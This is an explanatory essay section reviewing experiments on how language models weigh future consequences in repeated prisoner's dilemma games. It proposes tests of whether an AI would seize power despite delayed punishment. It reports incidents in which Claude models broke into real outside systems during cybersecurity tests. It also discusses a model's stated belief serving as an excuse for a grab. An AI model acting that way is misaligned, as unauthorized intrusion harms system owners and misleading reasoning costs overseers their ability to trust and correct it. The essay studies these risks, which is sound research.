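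### Language models told the odds of an ending

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put models from Google and OpenAI into tournaments with the payoffs used here. Each tournament began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies (including grim trigger and tit for tat) and of two language models. In each of five phases, everyone played everyone else, then successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. Before each move, a language model received the payoffs, the history of the match, the chance that the match would end after that round, and an instruction to maximize its total score.

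The chance of ending was 10, 25 or 75 per cent, which puts δ at 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Matches also stopped after 30 rounds, but few lasted that long. At δ = 0.25, an immediate grab against grim trigger is worth 5.33 points, while steady cooperation is worth only 4, so a player who wants points should grab. The table gives the share of moves on which the more advanced pair of models cooperated.

| Chance of ending | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
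|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini began to defect almost unconditionally once δ fell below 0.5, and the number of its copies rose from 2 to 16 of the 24 players. OpenAI's model kept cooperating and died out by the third phase. When a match has a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before there is any record of the opponent's play. Gemini was therefore probably responding to the stated odds rather than to its opponents' defections.

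The OpenAI model's cooperation rate rose from 87 to 96 per cent, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as the opposite of what Gemini did, but the shorter future may not have made the model more generous. They report that it never defected first in the 75 per cent tournament. A model that opens with cooperation and later retaliates against defectors will cooperate at a higher rate in short matches because it has less time to retaliate. It is more certain that the model failed to respond to odds that made defection profitable.

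Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so we can't tell from their results how much the outcome would vary between tournaments. Developers have since replaced all of these models. The models kept no memory between matches, so they were somewhat like people playing their first repeated game, although their training data included a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave six models Dal Bó's rules. They used the payoffs with a required patience of 0.54, so only the 75 per cent continuation chance exceeds the threshold. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices. The human figures combine both of Dal Bó's payoff sets, so the comparison is only approximate.

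| | Told there is one round | Told 0% chance of continuing | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 9 | 27 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 | 38 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 | 25 | 63 | 65 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 31 | 48 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 3 | 23 | 14 |
| o1 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A game with one round and a game with no chance of continuing are the same game, and people treated them alike. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 cooperated 38 per cent of the time when told the game had one round, but always cooperated when told it had no chance of continuing. When the chance of continuing rose from 50 to 75 per cent, five of the six models cooperated slightly less, and the sixth increased its cooperation by less than one percentage point. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models respond more to the mention of a future than to how likely it is.

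The low cooperation rates of o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, don't show that these models gave later rounds little weight, since even patient players defect if they expect each other to defect.

More recent results conflict. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gave models explicit discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 in a donation game, in which a player can give up some of its own payoff to give another player a larger benefit. Most models, especially those built for reasoning, cooperated more at higher discount factors. But in *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, changing the chance of another round made no clear difference when the game was simply repeated. When the models could also see information about each other's reputations, cooperation was more effective when another round was less likely, the reverse of what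 the theory predicts. The two studies used different games and instructions, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

Changing players' partners also shrinks the future, even when the number of rounds stays the same, because a victim can't retaliate against the player who wronged it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with earlier human data from games of 100 rounds. People cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28 per cent with changing partners. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, while Phi's cooperation rose from 28 to 50 per cent when partners changed. The prompt for fixed partners told the models that they were human decision-makers with limited ability to calculate, so these results are better evidence of how well small models imitate people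 than of how they would pursue a goal of their own.

### Known and undisclosed endings

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in many games, including ten-round games with a known ending, and found three patterns.

- Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round one and still did so 57 per cent of the time in round ten.
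- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in round one and more than half the time through round nine, then never in round ten.
- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time in every round.

Gemini 3 Pro often cooperated until the last round and then defected. Defecting in the last round earns more points at every discount factor, so we can't infer from that move how much weight the model puts on the future. We can infer a little more from round nine. Against grim trigger, defecting in round nine is worth 5 + δ, and waiting until round ten is worth 3 + 5δ. An agent that calculates correctly and wants only points will therefore wait if δ is at least 0.5, the same threshold as before. But an observer who sees the agent wait still can't tell whether its δ is 0.6 or 0.99.

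Claude can't be cooperating in the last round to protect later points, because there are none. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that its written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even at the end. He acknowledges that it may instead have failed to apply backward induction. People also cooperate in the last round, typically 10 to 20 per cent of the time.

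These patterns also changed quickly between versions. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, but was 48 per cent in the larger GPT-5.4. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 to 57 per cent over several generations. A developer's previous model is therefore weak evidence of how its next one will respond to an approaching end.

Analysts can also misinterpret cooperation if they forget that the players don't know when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own earlier study, which included a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every game lasted 15 rounds, and cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent throughout. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had at first compared this with the prediction for a known ending, which is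 defection in every round. But the prompts gave only the current round number and never said when the game would stop. Conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium for players who think the game may well continue, so the models' cooperation was not a failure to reason backwards from round 15.

The audit also found that a limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and that the software had silently recorded fixed moves as their choices. This invalidated the study's original profile of one model, Kimi K2. Researchers should check that a model chose to grab before trying to explain why.

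### A stated horizon and the model's own

When a model defects after being told that a game will probably end, it shows that it can respond to a stated horizon, but not how far ahead its own objective reaches. Gemini's instructions gave it the odds of the game ending and told it to maximize its total score, so a very patient system and a fully myopic one could both have followed them by defecting. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* goes further by assigning the discount factor itself, so a model can act impatiently in that study without being impatient.

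The experiments with people have the same limitation. Dal Bó paid students at the end of the session, and the rounds were only moments apart, so he set aside any preference they had for getting money sooner. A student who cared nothing about next year could still cooperate to earn more an hour later. His results are strong evidence that people respond to the chance of future punishment within a game, but they don't show what would restrain a general whose punishment might come ten years after the coup.

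It is also unclear whether points matter to a language model. Students in Dal Bó's experiment could spend the extra money they earned by defecting. A model may treat points as a target only because the prompt tells it to, and its training may have given it other aims, such as producing answers that people approve of. It might then cooperate at any stated discount factor because cooperation looks better to a reader.

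A match also takes a model only a few minutes, while the worry about seizing power is about consequences over months or years. A model could weigh all 15 rounds of a game equally and give no weight to anything after the conversation. A model that gave weight to the next decade could still defect in a one-round game, because nothing in the game affects the next decade.

### Three explanations of the same grab

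An agent that grabs when the other side would punish it heavily may have foreseen the punishment and given it little weight, believed that no punishment would come, or made an error, such as misreading the payoffs or adding them up wrongly. The grab can defeat the agent's own aims only in the last two cases.

A simple calculation shows why one grab can't separate the first two. Let the agent have a single opportunity to grab, and let b be the probability it gives to being caught. If the other side catches it, both defect forever. If not, both go on cooperating. The grab gains 2 points now and puts 2 points at risk in every later round, so the agent grabs when

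2 > b × 2δ/(1 − δ), or b < (1 − δ)/δ.

| Discount factor | Grabs if it thinks the chance of punishment is |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | anything up to 100% |
| 0.6 | below 67% |
| 0.75 | below 33% |
| 0.9 | below 11% |
| 0.99 | below 1% |

An observer who sees the power grab learns only that one of the cases in this table applied to the agent. An agent that expects the other side to defect soon regardless is in much the same position as one with a low b, because holding back wouldn't protect its future.

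Errors are harder to predict because they can go in either direction. In the tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending, Payne and Alloui-Cros quote a rare case in which Gemini cooperated. Gemini wrote that the expected length of the match was four rounds, which would be right for a 25 per cent chance, but the correct figure was 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the mistake shows the written reasoning was guiding the choice. The case is suggestive, but a stronger test would be to correct the number and see whether Gemini then defected.

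Anthropic recently revised an explanation of this kind. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems after being told that they were in a simulation. In July 2026 the company said that the models had apparently believed this, because they had written so in their reasoning. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) withdrew that explanation as too confident. Anthropic's researchers had rerun the models from points within the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies that saw the original evidence without the preceding task were much more likely to recognise it as real. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real but assumed it had permission, and it attacked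 much less often when the researchers added signs that it didn't. Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, not to an honest mistake alone. The researchers didn't vary the timing of a punishment, so these results don't measure the models' time horizons. But they show that a model's stated belief can be a poor explanation of what it does, and that changing one piece of evidence at a time can expose this.

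### An experiment that could separate them

An experimenter could apply the same method to punishment. Suppose a grab gains an agent 2 points but may lead to a penalty of 4 points. The experimenter could start with a situation in which the agent grabs, then rerun it many times, changing one thing each time.

| Change | If the agent gives later rounds little weight | If it expects no penalty | If it made an error of calculation |
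|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty comes in the same round | It stops | It continues, if it doubts this penalty too | It may stop, because the sum is easier |
| It sees every earlier offender pay the penalty | It continues | It stops | It probably continues |
| It sees a correct list of its payoffs in each round, with and without a penalty | It continues | It continues | It stops |

The list should not total the payoffs, because any total would assume a discount factor that might not be the agent's. The experimenter should also ask the agent to predict whether it will be punished, and reward accurate predictions separately. If the agent is a language model, the experimenter should show the same evidence to a second copy that has nothing to gain from the first copy seizing power. If the second copy expects the punishment and the first does not, the first copy's belief may be an excuse for seizing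 power.

Once the agent clearly expects the penalty and understands the payoffs, the experimenter can measure its discount factor by delaying the penalty. An agent refrains from a grab when the penalty comes d rounds later if

4δᵈ ≥ 2, or δᵈ ≥ 0.5.

If an agent refrains from grabbing when the penalty is delayed by six rounds but grabs when the delay is seven, its discount factor is between 0.89 and 0.91. If it refrains only when the penalty comes in the same round, its discount factor is below 0.5. The penalty must be equally certain at every delay, for example because a program imposes it automatically. Otherwise an agent might grab at long delays because it reasonably expects the punisher to forget.

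In experiments with language models, the prompt must not tell the model to maximize its score over the match, since the experiment would then measure how well the model follows that instruction. The reward should be something the model pursues without being told to, which the experimenter would have to establish first. Each condition also needs several wordings, because Claude 3.5's cooperation rate rose from 38 to 100 per cent when only the description of the game changed. An effect that large could easily hide the effect of a delay.

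An experiment can show whether a model's objective extends beyond its current task only if the delayed consequence falls outside that task. For example, the experimenter could let the model do slightly worse on one task in exchange for a much better result on a separate task next month. If the model understands and believes the offer but refuses it however large the later benefit is, its objective probably stops at the end of the current task. If it accepts, its objective may include next month's result, or it may only be acting on what it thinks its user wants. Telling the model that the user has no interest in the later task would help distinguish these explanations, though a model that has learned to please people might still guess what the experimenter hopes to see.
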